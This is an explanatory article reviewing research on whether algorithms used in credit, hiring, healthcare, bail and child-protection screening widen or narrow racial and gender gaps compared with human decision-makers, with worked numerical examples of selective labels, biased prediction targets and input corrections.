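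The clearest benefit went to people who had recently fallen seriously behind on a debt. At the strictest of the three risk limits that Zhao and Cochran simulated, logistic regression on credit files approved 8.5% of them. Machine learning raised this to 13.1%, and adding bank data raised it to 15%. In the sample, 12% of Black and Hispanic consumers had recently fallen this far behind, compared with 7% of white consumers, so the higher approval rates might narrow the racial gap in approvals.

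The study provides little evidence about people with thin files. Its sample of more than 400,000 included only about 2,000 people without a standard credit score and about 3,000 with a score but no more than two accounts, which Zhao and Cochran considered too few for reliable results. They expect bank data to help this group most, which is plausible but untested in their data. A related study of more than 38,000 small-business loans from two fintech lenders offers some indirect support. FinRegLab (2025) reports that bank data were especially useful for judging new firms and owners short of money, who often struggle to get credit.

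Rent records could help for a similar reason. Credit scores are more accurate for people who have had a mortgage, and minority applicants are less likely to have had one. Years of rent paid on time might give a lender some of the same evidence. But if landlords report only missed payments, the records would help lenders identify more bad risks but wouldn't help reliable tenants show that they pay on time.

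Lenders' decisions also affect how much information future credit files contain. A person who can't get a loan can't build a record of repaying one, so Blattner and Nelson warn that unequal access to credit today can make some people's files less informative than others' later. A better model trained on those files would not supply the missing history.

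## What happened when employers let tests and algorithms choose applicants?

Employers have no measure of a good hire as clear as a lender's record of whether a borrower repaid. Researchers instead look at how long workers stayed, how much they produced, or whether the employer's interviewers wanted them. The interviewers' judgement may itself be biased.

Software also tends to handle only the early stages of hiring. *Hiring with Algorithmic Fairness Constraints* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2023) points out that people almost always make the final decision. An algorithm can therefore change who gets an interview without changing who gets the job.

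### A personality test in 1,363 stores

*Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) examines a US retail chain whose 1,363 stores switched from informal hiring to a job test over a year. Before the change, applicants filled in a paper form, and the store manager phoned people for an interview when a job came up. From June 1999 the chain installed computer kiosks where people applied and took a 100-question personality test, which measured traits such as conscientiousness. The manager then received a colour for each applicant: red for the lowest-scoring quarter, yellow for the next quarter and green for the top half. Managers still interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire, but the chain strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone with a red score. Fewer than 1% of new workers had one.

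Black and Hispanic applicants scored lower on average. In the year after the change, 28% of Black applicants and 25% of Hispanic applicants got a red score, compared with 21% of white applicants. A red score almost ruled a person out, so one might have expected minority hiring to fall.

Stores adopted a hiring test at different times, so Autor and Scarborough could compare stores that had adopted it with those that had not yet. In a sample of 33,924 hires, the test changed each racial group's share of new workers by less than half a percentage point, which chance could easily explain. Stores in areas with more non-white residents already hired more non-white workers, and the test did not weaken that link. Workers hired with the test stayed about 22 days longer on average, a gain of 12%. The gain was 23 days for both Black and white workers and about 13 days for Hispanic workers, though the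 Hispanic estimate is less certain.

A test harms a group only if it rates the group lower than managers already did. Suppose a manager rates applicants out of 100 after an interview, then averages that rating with a test score. On the test, group A averages 60 and group B averages 57. The effect on group B depends on how the manager rated its members after the interview.

| Manager's average rating, A and B | Test average, A and B | Combined average, A and B | Likely effect on hiring from B |
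|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 57 | 60 and 57 | 60 and 57 | Little change |
| 60 and 60 | 60 and 57 | 60 and 58.5 | Falls |
| 60 and 52 | 60 and 57 | 60 and 54.5 | Rises |

The retail chain seems to fit the first row. Managers' judgements already reflected a difference between groups about as large as the one the test measured, so the test mainly changed whom they hired within each group.

How long workers stayed supports this. Before the test, white workers stayed 183 days on average and Black workers 138. The researchers simulated what an unbiased test would have changed if managers had been biased, and neither predicted pattern appeared. If managers had been too generous to Black applicants, the test would have reduced Black hiring slightly and lengthened Black workers' stays by about 6 days more than white workers'. If managers had been too harsh, it would have narrowed the gap between the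 white and Black shares of new workers by about 4 percentage points.

Autor and Scarborough conclude that both the managers and the test were unbiased. The hiring result alone can't support this conclusion, because hiring would also have stayed the same if the managers and the test had been equally biased. To rule that out, they assume that length of stay is a fair measure of a worker's quality. But a Black employee might leave sooner because of how a store treats its staff, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out racial bias in the measure. The finding that the test did not reduce minority hiring doesn't depend on this assumption.

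A raw gap in hiring rates remained after the change, with the chain hiring about 10% of white applicants and 7% of Black and Hispanic applicants. The researchers had no record of who applied before the kiosks arrived, so they can't tell whether the test left hiring rates unchanged or whether it changed them and a shift in applications offset the effect. Applications may have shifted because, for example, the kiosks asked people to consent to a criminal background check, which may have discouraged some from applying.

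The result may not apply to other tests, because the average scores of Black and white applicants differed by 0.19 standard deviations on this one, less than on many tests of cognitive ability. Scarborough was also affiliated with the company that supplied the test and the data, although the data-sharing agreement placed no limits on the study's conclusions except that they be factually accurate.

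### Managers who hired against the test

The retail study shows the effect of giving managers a test, but not whether managers were right when they ignored it. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined this at 15 firms hiring for low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. The firms' test also sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, and managers could still hire whomever they preferred. In their working paper, Hoffman and colleagues estimate that introducing the test made workers stay in the job about a quarter longer.

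For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted every higher-scoring applicant left unhired as one override. They then divided the total by the largest number of overrides possible. Suppose four green and two yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each has passed over three greens for a yellow, which counts as three overrides. Hiring both yellows would have produced the maximum of eight, so the override rate is three-eighths, or 38%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

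Managers who overrode the test more often hired people who left sooner. An override rate one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) above average was associated with stays about 6% shorter. The test also helped firms less where overrides were common. It lengthened stays by about 26% at locations with an average override rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

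Some of these overrides may have innocent explanations. The data do not include job offers, so if every green applicant turned a job down, hiring a yellow one would look like an override. But the pattern also held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. When a manager hired a red applicant first and a yellow or green applicant from the same pool in a later month, the applicants initially passed over stayed 12 to 14% longer than the red ones. Managers might have accepted shorter stays in return for faster workers, but data from the six firms that recorded output per hour showed no sign of this.

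Hoffman and colleagues measure the quality of hires, not disparity between groups. They call some managers biased, but they use the word for any preference or mistake that doesn't serve the firm, such as favouring people who share the manager's hobbies. The length of workers' stays can't show whether the managers' overrides made the workforce more or less diverse.

### How can an algorithm improve on the people it learned from?

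These job tests gave managers new information about applicants. An algorithm that screens résumés usually uses only information that recruiters already have, and it often learns from their past decisions. If those decisions were biased, the algorithm might repeat the bias. This seems to have happened with a tool that Amazon abandoned after it marked down résumés containing the word "women's".

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that the outcome depends on how consistent the recruiters were. In an invented example based on Cowgill's model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses which of two applicants to interview, one from an elite college and one from an ordinary college. If interviewed, 20% of the elite graduates would pass and get an offer, compared with 40% of the others. The recruiter prefers elite graduates anyway, but sometimes picks the other applicant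 because of mood, tiredness or chance.

The employer then trains an algorithm to predict which applicants get an offer. The algorithm's designers don't know who got an interview, so they count everyone the recruiter rejected as a failure.

| | Inconsistent recruiter | Consistent recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| How often the recruiter picks the ordinary-college applicant | 40% | 20% |
| Ordinary-college applicants with an offer on record | 16% | 8% |
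| Elite-college applicants with an offer on record | 12% | 16% |
| Whom the algorithm picks | Ordinary college | Elite college |
| Interviews that lead to an offer, recruiter | 28% | 24% |
| Interviews that lead to an offer, algorithm | 40% | 20% |

The inconsistent recruiter's lapses produce enough successful interviews with ordinary-college applicants for the algorithm to learn that these applicants do better. The consistent recruiter produces too few, so the algorithm turns that recruiter's preference into a fixed rule, and ordinary-college applicants lose even the 20% chance they had before.

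If p₀ is the pass rate of the group the recruiter favours and p₁ is the higher pass rate of the other group, the algorithm picks the better group only when the recruiter had picked it more often than

p₀ / (p₀ + p₁)

In the example, this is one-third of the time. If 60% of ordinary-college applicants would pass, it falls to one-quarter. So correcting a mistake takes less inconsistency when the mistake does more harm.

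The argument has limits, several of which Cowgill sets out. It holds only if the recruiter's lapses are random. If the recruiter chose ordinary-college applicants only after noticing something impressive that the data leave out, those applicants' results would make the whole group look better than it is. Biased interviewers are a bigger problem. Suppose they fail half of the ordinary-college applicants who deserve to pass. Both groups then have a recorded pass rate of 20%, and the algorithm will never prefer the ordinary-college applicants, who are the better group, unless the recruiter was already picking them more than half the time. Cowgill also suggests that recruiters' bias about some characteristics, such as degree subject, may be inconsistent enough for an algorithm to correct, while their bias about race or gender may be too consistent.

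### A randomised test of résumé screening

Cowgill tested these ideas at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company trained an algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would get an offer, using the education, work history, skills and other words on each résumé. In the experiment, the algorithm overrode the decisions of experienced human screeners for a random selection of applicants. The interviewers did not know about the experiment, so they could not favour the algorithm's candidates or mark them down.

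Candidates whom only the algorithm liked were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the human screeners liked. They were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and after joining they were more productive by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. The algorithm was especially good at finding people with strong soft skills, such as leadership, which many people would expect a human to judge better.

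There is less evidence on gaps between groups. Cowgill reports that the algorithm increased hiring of "non-traditional" candidates, such as graduates of less selective colleges and people with no referral or previous experience. The paper's introduction includes women and racial minorities among those who benefited, but its abstract does not mention them, and neither gives the size of any change in a racial or gender gap. The gains also came in unusually favourable conditions. The company wanted to hire every engineer who met its standard, so interviewing one applicant did not take a job from another. An employer with a single vacancy would have to reject one applicant to hire another.

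The experiment also suggests that an algorithm's internal weights can be a poor guide to whom it helps. Suppose screeners deduct 30 points from applicants without experience and an algorithm deducts 10. The algorithm penalizes inexperience, yet inexperienced applicants would be better off with it. Cowgill found that the sign of a weight was often the opposite of the algorithm's actual effect on a group's chances. For this reason, Cowgill and Tucker (2019), in *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias*, argue that regulators should judge an algorithm by comparing its outcomes with those of existing human decisions, not by how its designers built it.

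### An algorithm that seeks out unfamiliar applicants

In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) designed an algorithm that experiments deliberately, rather than depending on recruiters' accidental experiments as Cowgill's did. They used records from a large US company that recruits for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Their 2024 preprint describes 88,666 applications made between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and only 10% of interviews led to a hire. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires.

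The researchers compared two algorithms. The first, a standard model, estimated each applicant's chance of being hired after an interview and picked those with the highest chances. It learned only from people who had been interviewed, so unlike Cowgill's algorithm, it did not count every rejected applicant as a failure. But it initially had data from just 2,617 interviews, few of them with Black or Hispanic applicants. If a model predicts poorly for an unfamiliar kind of applicant, it may never pick enough of them for interviews to correct the error.

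The second algorithm added an exploration bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty of the prediction

The uncertainty is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the data. The algorithm adds 1.96 times this uncertainty to each applicant's estimated quality, which gives the top of a 95% confidence interval, so it ranks people by how good they could plausibly be.

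Suppose one applicant has a familiar background, a predicted chance of 30% and an uncertainty of 3 points. Another has an unusual background, a predicted chance of 25% and an uncertainty of 8 points. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher. The second algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty, which brings their scores to about 36 and 41, so it ranks the second applicant higher. As the company interviews more people with the unusual background, the uncertainty might shrink to 3 points. If the predicted chance is still 25%, the score drops to 31 and the first applicant ranks higher again. If the interviews go well and the predicted chance rises to 35%, applicants with the unusual background still rank higher, even though their bonus is no larger than anyone else's.

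Li and colleagues simulated both algorithms on applications from 2018 and 2019. Each one picked as many people for interview as the recruiters had.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black and Hispanic | White | Asian | Women | Share of interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (All applicants) | 13.3% | 29% | 58% | 33% | – |
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 57% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 40% | 56% | 41% | 32% |
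| Model with exploration bonus | 24.3% | 33% | 43% | 38% | 27% |

These shares imply that recruiters interviewed about 4% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 6% of everyone else, a raw gap of about 2 percentage points. The standard model would have selected 1.8% and 6.3% of the two groups, respectively, for interviews, more than doubling the gap. The exploration bonus would have reversed the gap, selecting about 10% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 5% of everyone else.

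The standard model would have chosen candidates more accurately but reduced racial diversity. It would also have raised the share of women, so the same algorithm can narrow one gap while widening another.

The hire rates for the two algorithms are estimates because of selective labels. Li and colleagues inferred rejected applicants' chances of being hired from those of similar applicants who had been interviewed. Recruiters probably had little extra information that could make these estimates misleading, since they saw little beyond a standardised résumé and never met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones. If recruiters had been good at spotting hidden quality, the strict ones' choices should have been hired more often.

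A live system might still behave differently, because an algorithm in the simulation could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also interviewed. If it picked 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it learned from those five. It would therefore stay uncertain about theatre graduates for longer than a live system would, and might keep giving them a large bonus.

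Both algorithms also use the company's hiring decision as the measure of a good applicant. If interviewers were biased against a group, an algorithm would learn to give that group lower scores. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for a small number of workers. These agreed more with the algorithms' scores than with the recruiters' preferences, but managers' ratings can also be biased.

The exploration bonus can also disadvantage applicants from backgrounds on which the algorithm already has a lot of data, by ranking them below less promising applicants. Asian applicants' share of interviews fell from 57% under the recruiters to 43% under the algorithm. These shares alone don't show how the conditional gap changed.

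The main version of the algorithm also used race, ethnicity and gender as inputs, which could lead to a legal claim of disparate treatment. When the researchers removed those inputs, the algorithm still picked more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than recruiters did. Compared with the main version, it picked more Asian applicants and fewer white ones. An employer could get much of the gain in diversity without setting quotas or using those inputs. Whether the gain lasts depends on how the new interviewees perform, because the bonus shrinks as the algorithm learns.

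Cowgill's algorithm and Li and colleagues' standard model both learned from past hiring, yet Cowgill reports gains for racial minorities and Li and colleagues found a large loss. One possible reason is that Cowgill's company had several hundred thousand past applications, so its recruiters had probably taken a chance on many more unusual candidates. That would fit Cowgill's theory, but the companies and their applicants also differed in other ways. The retail chain's test could affect minority hiring less than either algorithm could, because managers still interviewed applicants and the test's scores differed only modestly between groups.

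### AI that conducts the interview

AI can now also interview applicants. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes an experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. The magazine belongs to the business school where Jabarian works. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every case, human recruiters assessed the interview and a standardised test, then made the hiring decision.

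Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer than those interviewed by a person. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 applicants interviewed by a person received offers, 112 of every 1,000 interviewed by the AI would. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there after 30 days. Most recruiters surveyed had expected the AI to do no better than a person. Among applicants who had a choice, 80% chose the AI.

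The AI seems to have helped because applicants gave it clearer and more relevant answers, which gave recruiters better information. In principle, this could reduce statistical discrimination. But as with credit files, it would narrow a gap only if recruiters learned more about the applicants they had been underestimating.

The reported results don't show whether that happened. In a survey, applicants interviewed by the AI reported half as much gender discrimination as those interviewed by a person. This is encouraging, but the survey measures how applicants felt they were treated, and they could not see how a recruiter later judged their answers. The 12% rise in offers could have gone equally to men and women, or mostly to one group.

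## How do the prediction target and the data decide the result?

Many institutions have no record of what they care about, such as how sick a patient is or whether a defendant will commit a crime. Designers then have to train an algorithm to predict something else, and their choice can create a gap between groups or remove one.

### Health costs and knee pain

US health systems use a commercial algorithm to find patients who need extra help with complex health problems. Patients who score in the 97th percentile or above qualify automatically, and those from the 55th to the 96th may qualify if their doctor agrees, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. The algorithm predicts how much a patient's care will cost, since sick people usually cost more. But *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer,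 Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with 26% more chronic illnesses at the 97th percentile.

The bias came from using cost as the prediction target. Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally sick white patients. If a health system spent $10,000 on a white patient and $8,000 on a Black patient with the same illnesses, the Black patient would have to be 25% sicker to reach the same cost. An algorithm could predict every patient's costs perfectly and still have this bias, so comparing its predictions with actual costs would not reveal the problem.

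Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also retrained the algorithm on data about patients' health. PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased* reports that the original algorithm failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions in Black patients, and that the new version cut that number to fewer than 8,000. These figures compare one prediction target with another, so they don't show whether doctors working without a score would have chosen patients more fairly than the original algorithm did.

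Doctors' judgements can be a poor target too. Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than other patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, such as from stress. Or the grading system, which dates back decades to studies of white British populations, might miss something inside the knee. In 2021 Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan, who had both worked on the health study, tested these explanations with three colleagues.

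They trained a neural network, a flexible model with many adjustable weights, to predict from the X-ray alone how much pain each patient reported. If they had trained it to reproduce the radiologists' grades, it would have learned to miss whatever the radiologists missed. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from patients who were not in the training data.

| Patients compared | Racial gap in pain score | Share of gap explained |
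|---|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points | – |
| Those with the same radiologist's grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Those with the same prediction from the network | 6.1 points | 43% |

Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from damage that is visible on an X-ray but doesn't affect the standard grade. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within each racial group, so it was not simply inferring race from the image. The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it was using, and more than half of the gap remained unexplained.

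The choice of patients in the training data also mattered. Networks trained on a diverse group explained nearly five times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. A network trained on the same number of X-rays, but none from Black patients, explained only 2.3 times as much as the grades.

In a simulation where surgeons used the network's predictions to decide who was eligible for a knee replacement, the eligible share of Black patients' knees rose from 11% to 22%. The simulation doesn't show how the additional patients would fare after surgery.

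### Copying past choices

Employers often use past hiring decisions as the prediction target because they have plenty of them. A prediction that matches an unfair decision then counts as correct. A well-known example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which Cowgill and Tucker list among the high-profile allegations of algorithmic bias. Little is public about how Amazon built it, but the usual explanation is that it learned from the company's past applicants, most of whom were men. Deleting words such as "women's" from the data may not help much, because the name of a college or a sport can also indicate an applicant's gender.

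A model that copies past decisions can also enlarge their bias. Suppose recruiters interview 60% of applicants from one college and 40% from another. A model that knows only the college, and has to predict yes or no for each applicant, will match the recruiters' decisions most often if it predicts yes for everyone from the first college and no for everyone from the second. If the employer follows those predictions, the gap in interview rates grows from 20 percentage points to 100.

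Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, found a milder version of this in ProPublica's COMPAS data. COMPAS rated Black defendants high-risk 2.07 times as often as other defendants. The researchers trained a logistic regression on the same records, apparently to reproduce those ratings, and the new model's ratio was higher, at 2.66.

### Rearrest as a measure of crime

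Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their records show only whom the police arrest. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite US figures in which Black people account for an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, an algorithm can predict rearrest accurately and still overstate that group's risk of offending.

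Adding more data can make this worse, as Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Sharad Goel argued in a 2024 paper that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote. Imagine two people who each have one past arrest. The first lives where police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the second lives where they make one for a tenth. The second has probably committed more offences, so suppose the first will commit two next year and the second will commit four. On average, the first will be arrested once and the second 0.4 times. Telling the algorithm where they live improves its predictions of rearrest, but it also makes the algorithm rank the person who will commit fewer offences as the greater risk.

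One possible remedy is a fairness constraint, a condition that a model's predictions must meet, such as giving each group high-risk labels at the same rate. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai imposed that constraint, accuracy on the recorded outcome fell by about 31% for Black defendants and 5% for everyone else. Critics of such constraints would count this lost accuracy against them, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the recorded outcome is itself biased, so a model that matches it less closely may match true reoffending more closely.

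Labelling two groups high-risk at the same rate may be reasonable even when their rearrest rates differ, but rearrest data can't confirm this because they miss people who reoffend without being caught. Suppose police rearrest 20% of group A and 30% of group B. If they catch half of the reoffenders in A and three-quarters of those in B, then 40% of each group reoffends, and equal labelling is reasonable. If they catch half of the reoffenders in both groups, the true rates are 40% and 60%, and equal labelling understates the risk in group B. The rearrest records are the same in both cases. Even when equal labelling is right overall, it doesn't ensure that the model picks the right people within each group.

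The article's error counts are also hard to interpret because it uses the term "false positives" inconsistently. Under the constraint, one type of error among Black defendants fell from 63 to 2, while another, which the article calls false positives, rose from 107 to 250. The article defines these as people wrongly rated high-risk, but later discusses them as future offenders whom a court would release.

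A court could instead change the target. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, suggest predicting serious offences, for which officers have less discretion over whether to make an arrest, or predicting convictions. But arrests for violent crime are rare, which leaves less training data, and convictions may be biased too.

### How differences in inputs add up to a gap

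An algorithm with a sound target can still have a conditional gap because of its inputs. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, show how this happens in linear scores, which multiply each fact about a person by a weight and add up the results:

score = (weight₁ × input₁) + (weight₂ × input₂) + …

Now compare members of two groups who would behave the same way if released. The difference between their average scores is the sum of the differences in their inputs, each multiplied by its weight:

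conditional gap in scores = sum of (conditional difference in each input × that input's weight)

In an invented example, a score uses only past convictions and pending cases. Police and prosecutors have been tougher on group B, so its members have longer records than equally risky members of group A.

| Input | How much higher for B, given the same outcome | Weight | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
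| Past convictions | 0.5 | 0.06 | 3 points |
| Pending cases | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 point |
| **Total** | | | **4 points** |

The score is 4 percentage points higher for members of group B than for equally risky members of group A, although it doesn't use group membership. An input that differed greatly between the groups but had no weight would add nothing to this gap, and an input on which group B looked safer would reduce it. Dropping convictions from the score might not remove all 3 points, because people with many convictions tend to have more pending cases, and a refitted model would probably give pending cases a larger weight.

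In their 2024 working paper, Arnold and colleagues apply the formula to New York bail cases, using a model that uses 12 facts about the defendant's charge and criminal record. Nearly all of them raised Black defendants' scores relative to those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The total gap was 2.5 percentage points, or about 8%. This is a gap in risk scores, so it isn't directly comparable with the team's earlier estimate of 7.9 points, which was for release recommendations from a different model.

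### Removing the gap

The formula suggests a correction. If the groups' inputs no longer differ among people with the same outcome, no linear score based on those inputs can have a conditional gap. Arnold and colleagues therefore adjust each input before fitting the model:

adjusted input = input − (conditional difference × G)

Here G is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. In the invented example, the designers would subtract 0.5 from each group B member's number of convictions and 0.10 from their number of pending cases. Someone in group B with two convictions would count as having 1.5. Subtracting the whole raw difference in convictions would generally be wrong, because part of it may reflect a real difference in risk.

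The conditional differences depend on everyone's outcomes, so the researchers estimated them by extrapolating across judges, as in their earlier New York studies.

The corrected model had no conditional gap, and its mean squared error (the average squared difference between prediction and outcome) was 12.1% lower than the conventional model's. Arnold and colleagues call this a rare "free lunch". But the gain in accuracy came from accounting for selective labels, which alone cut the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the racial gap. Adjusting the inputs then removed the gap but lost a small part of that gain in accuracy.

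The correction is legally risky because it requires the court to know each defendant's race and to score people with identical records differently. Defendants could claim disparate treatment if the court makes the correction, or disparate impact if it leaves the gap in place. Arnold and colleagues say the legal standing of their method is unclear. They also acknowledge that an algorithm without a conditional gap will generally fail some other test of fairness, as Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem implies.

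The method also doesn't correct errors in the target itself. If rearrest records overstate Black defendants' misconduct, the correction will match defendants whose actual misconduct differs. But Arnold and colleagues found similar results when they counted only missed court dates as misconduct, which depend less on policing.

Ludwig and Mullainathan give another reason to let an algorithm use race. In their example, half of a city's arrests of minority residents are false, while none of its arrests of white residents are. If a genuine past arrest raises a person's risk by 20 points and a false one doesn't raise it, an arrest should add 20 points for a white defendant and an average of 10 for a minority defendant. A model without data on race has to use the same weight for both groups, perhaps 15, and will overstate the risk of minority defendants with arrest records. A model with data on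 race can learn to give minority defendants' arrests less weight. But this works only if the target is sound. If the target is rearrest and police keep making false arrests, an old false arrest may be a good predictor of the next one.

### When biased selection helps the group it harmed

Selective labels can lead an algorithm to favour the group that past decision-makers held to a higher standard. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth call this bias reversal.

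Suppose two groups each contain 100 applicants with identical résumés. In each group, 20 applicants have a 90% chance of doing the job well, 40 have a 60% chance and 40 have a 30% chance. A manager can tell which is which from meeting them, but nobody records the manager's impressions. The manager hires anyone from group A with at least a 50% chance but requires at least 80% from group B. Of the 60 people hired from group A, 42 do well, compared with 18 of the 20 hired from group B.

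The employer then trains an algorithm on the résumés and group membership. Its predictions depend on what the designers count as the outcome.

| What the algorithm predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance, using only people who were hired | 70% | 90% |
| Whether the manager hired the person | 60% | 20% |
| Performance, counting everyone rejected as a failure | 42% | 18% |
| *True share of all applicants who would do well* | *54%* | *54%* |

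The first algorithm favours group B because the manager accepted only that group's best applicants. The other two inherit the manager's bias. A tool that copies past choices, as Amazon's may have done, belongs in the second row. Cowgill's résumé screener belongs in the third, so it could correct recruiters' bias only where they had been inconsistent.

Bias reversal also depends on the manager having useful information that is not in the file. If the manager's impressions were worthless, the people hired would be no better than those rejected, and the higher standard for group B would not make its hires look better. The company's recruiters in Li and colleagues' study knew little beyond the résumé, which may be one reason the standard model did not favour Black and Hispanic applicants.

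The effect can fail in other ways. Rambachan and Roth assume that the outcome is accurate, so their result doesn't apply if supervisors give members of group B unfairly low performance ratings. They also assume that the original bias is a different standard for each group, and note that stereotypes or poorer information about one group might have other effects. Removing group membership from the data can also eliminate the effect. In the example, the first algorithm would then predict 75% for everyone, because 60 of the 80 people hired did well, and group B would lose its advantage. If other facts partly reveal a person's group, the gap in predictions can move in either direction.

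Even when the reversal happens, the predictions are wrong. An employer who hired every group B applicant with this résumé would expect 90% to do well, but only 54% would.

Rambachan and Roth tested the theory on records of New York police stops that included more than 350,000 searches. Officers who are biased against Black pedestrians search more Black pedestrians who are carrying nothing, which makes them look safer as a group in the search records. The researchers left the officers' stated reasons for each stop out of the algorithm's data, then discarded some searches to create sets of records with different amounts of bias. As the bias grew, an algorithm trained on what the searches found placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. Algorithms that predicted who would be searched, or assumed that everyone who wasn't searched was carrying nothing, placed more Black pedestrians in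 that half.

The researchers built the bias into the simulation, so it confirms how the effect works but not how large the effect is in practice. The New York bail results suggest it can be small. Correcting for selective labels hardly changed the racial gap in risk scores, but it should have changed the gap noticeably if judges' release decisions had strongly affected it. However, that model did not use race, so the theory doesn't clearly predict which way the gap should have moved.

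### Why poorly built algorithms reach use

Researchers know how to test for most of these problems, but courts and hospitals still use algorithms that have them. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that algorithms in criminal justice fail "because of shoddy construction", and that these algorithms stay in use because nobody has to fix them.

Government agencies often buy their algorithms from outside companies, which know much more about the product than the buyer does and may have different interests. Few of these algorithms are properly evaluated before use. Sometimes the company has solved the wrong problem. For example, agencies often assign people to social programmes by their predicted risk of involvement in crime. They should want to know who would benefit most, because the people at highest risk may not be the ones the programme helps.

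Regulation did little to make up for this in 2021, when Ludwig and Mullainathan wrote. The US Food and Drug Administration requires trials before a company can sell a new medicine, but algorithms faced no similar requirement. Discrimination law was designed for human decision-makers, so it discourages the use of race even where race data could reduce bias. It also doesn't guarantee outsiders access to the data and models they would need to check for bias. Ludwig and Mullainathan think bias in algorithms is easier to find and fix than bias in people, but their argument depends on that access. The health algorithm was already affecting millions of patients when Obermeyer and colleagues published their findings.

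Ludwig and Mullainathan's main example of a well-built algorithm is a bail risk tool that their own research centre helped develop for New York City. The city's previous tool, in use since 2003, recommended release for 41% of white defendants and 32% of Black defendants. The new one, introduced in November 2019, recommended release for 83.5% and 83.9%. Better predictions probably don't fully explain why the gap closed, because the city also adopted a much more lenient threshold, and a raw gap tends to shrink when a tool recommends release for nearly everyone. Judges still made the final decisions, and their release rate was 3 percentage points higher for white defendants than for Black defendants.

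## Does leaving the final say to a person reduce bias?

Judges in New York had the final say on bail, and their decisions had a small racial gap that the new bail tool's recommendations did not. Supporters of human review expect people to correct an algorithm's unfair recommendations instead. The best evidence that this can happen comes from child protection, where several US agencies now show staff a risk score before they decide which families to investigate.

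### Allegheny County's hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. State law requires the county to investigate some reports, mainly those alleging abuse. For the rest, mostly reports of neglect, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report from 1 to 20 using records of the family's past contact with child protection, the courts and other services. The tool doesn't use race. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

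The tool predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county dropped that target because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by the county's human services department.

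A racial gap is harder to interpret in child welfare than in bail decisions, because an investigation can protect a child but can also put a blameless family through an ordeal. If an agency investigates Black families more often, it may be investigating too many of them, or it may be missing white children in danger.

The best-known result comes from *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The team calculated that the first version of the tool, acting alone, would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children investigated, compared with 9 points when screeners used the tool. The county then supplied corrected data, and the team published revised figures in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton,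 Cheng and colleagues, 2022). Under the tool alone, 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children would have been investigated, a gap of 17.9 points. When screeners used the tool, the shares were 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points.

Part of that difference arises because more families are investigated in the simulation. Acting on every high score would mean investigating about 59% of these children, while screeners investigated 47%. If only the children in the tool's top category were investigated, about 27% of the total, the gap would be 11.7 points. If the tool were used to select 47% of the children, the gap would probably fall between the gaps at 27% and 59%, so it would still be larger than the screeners' gap.

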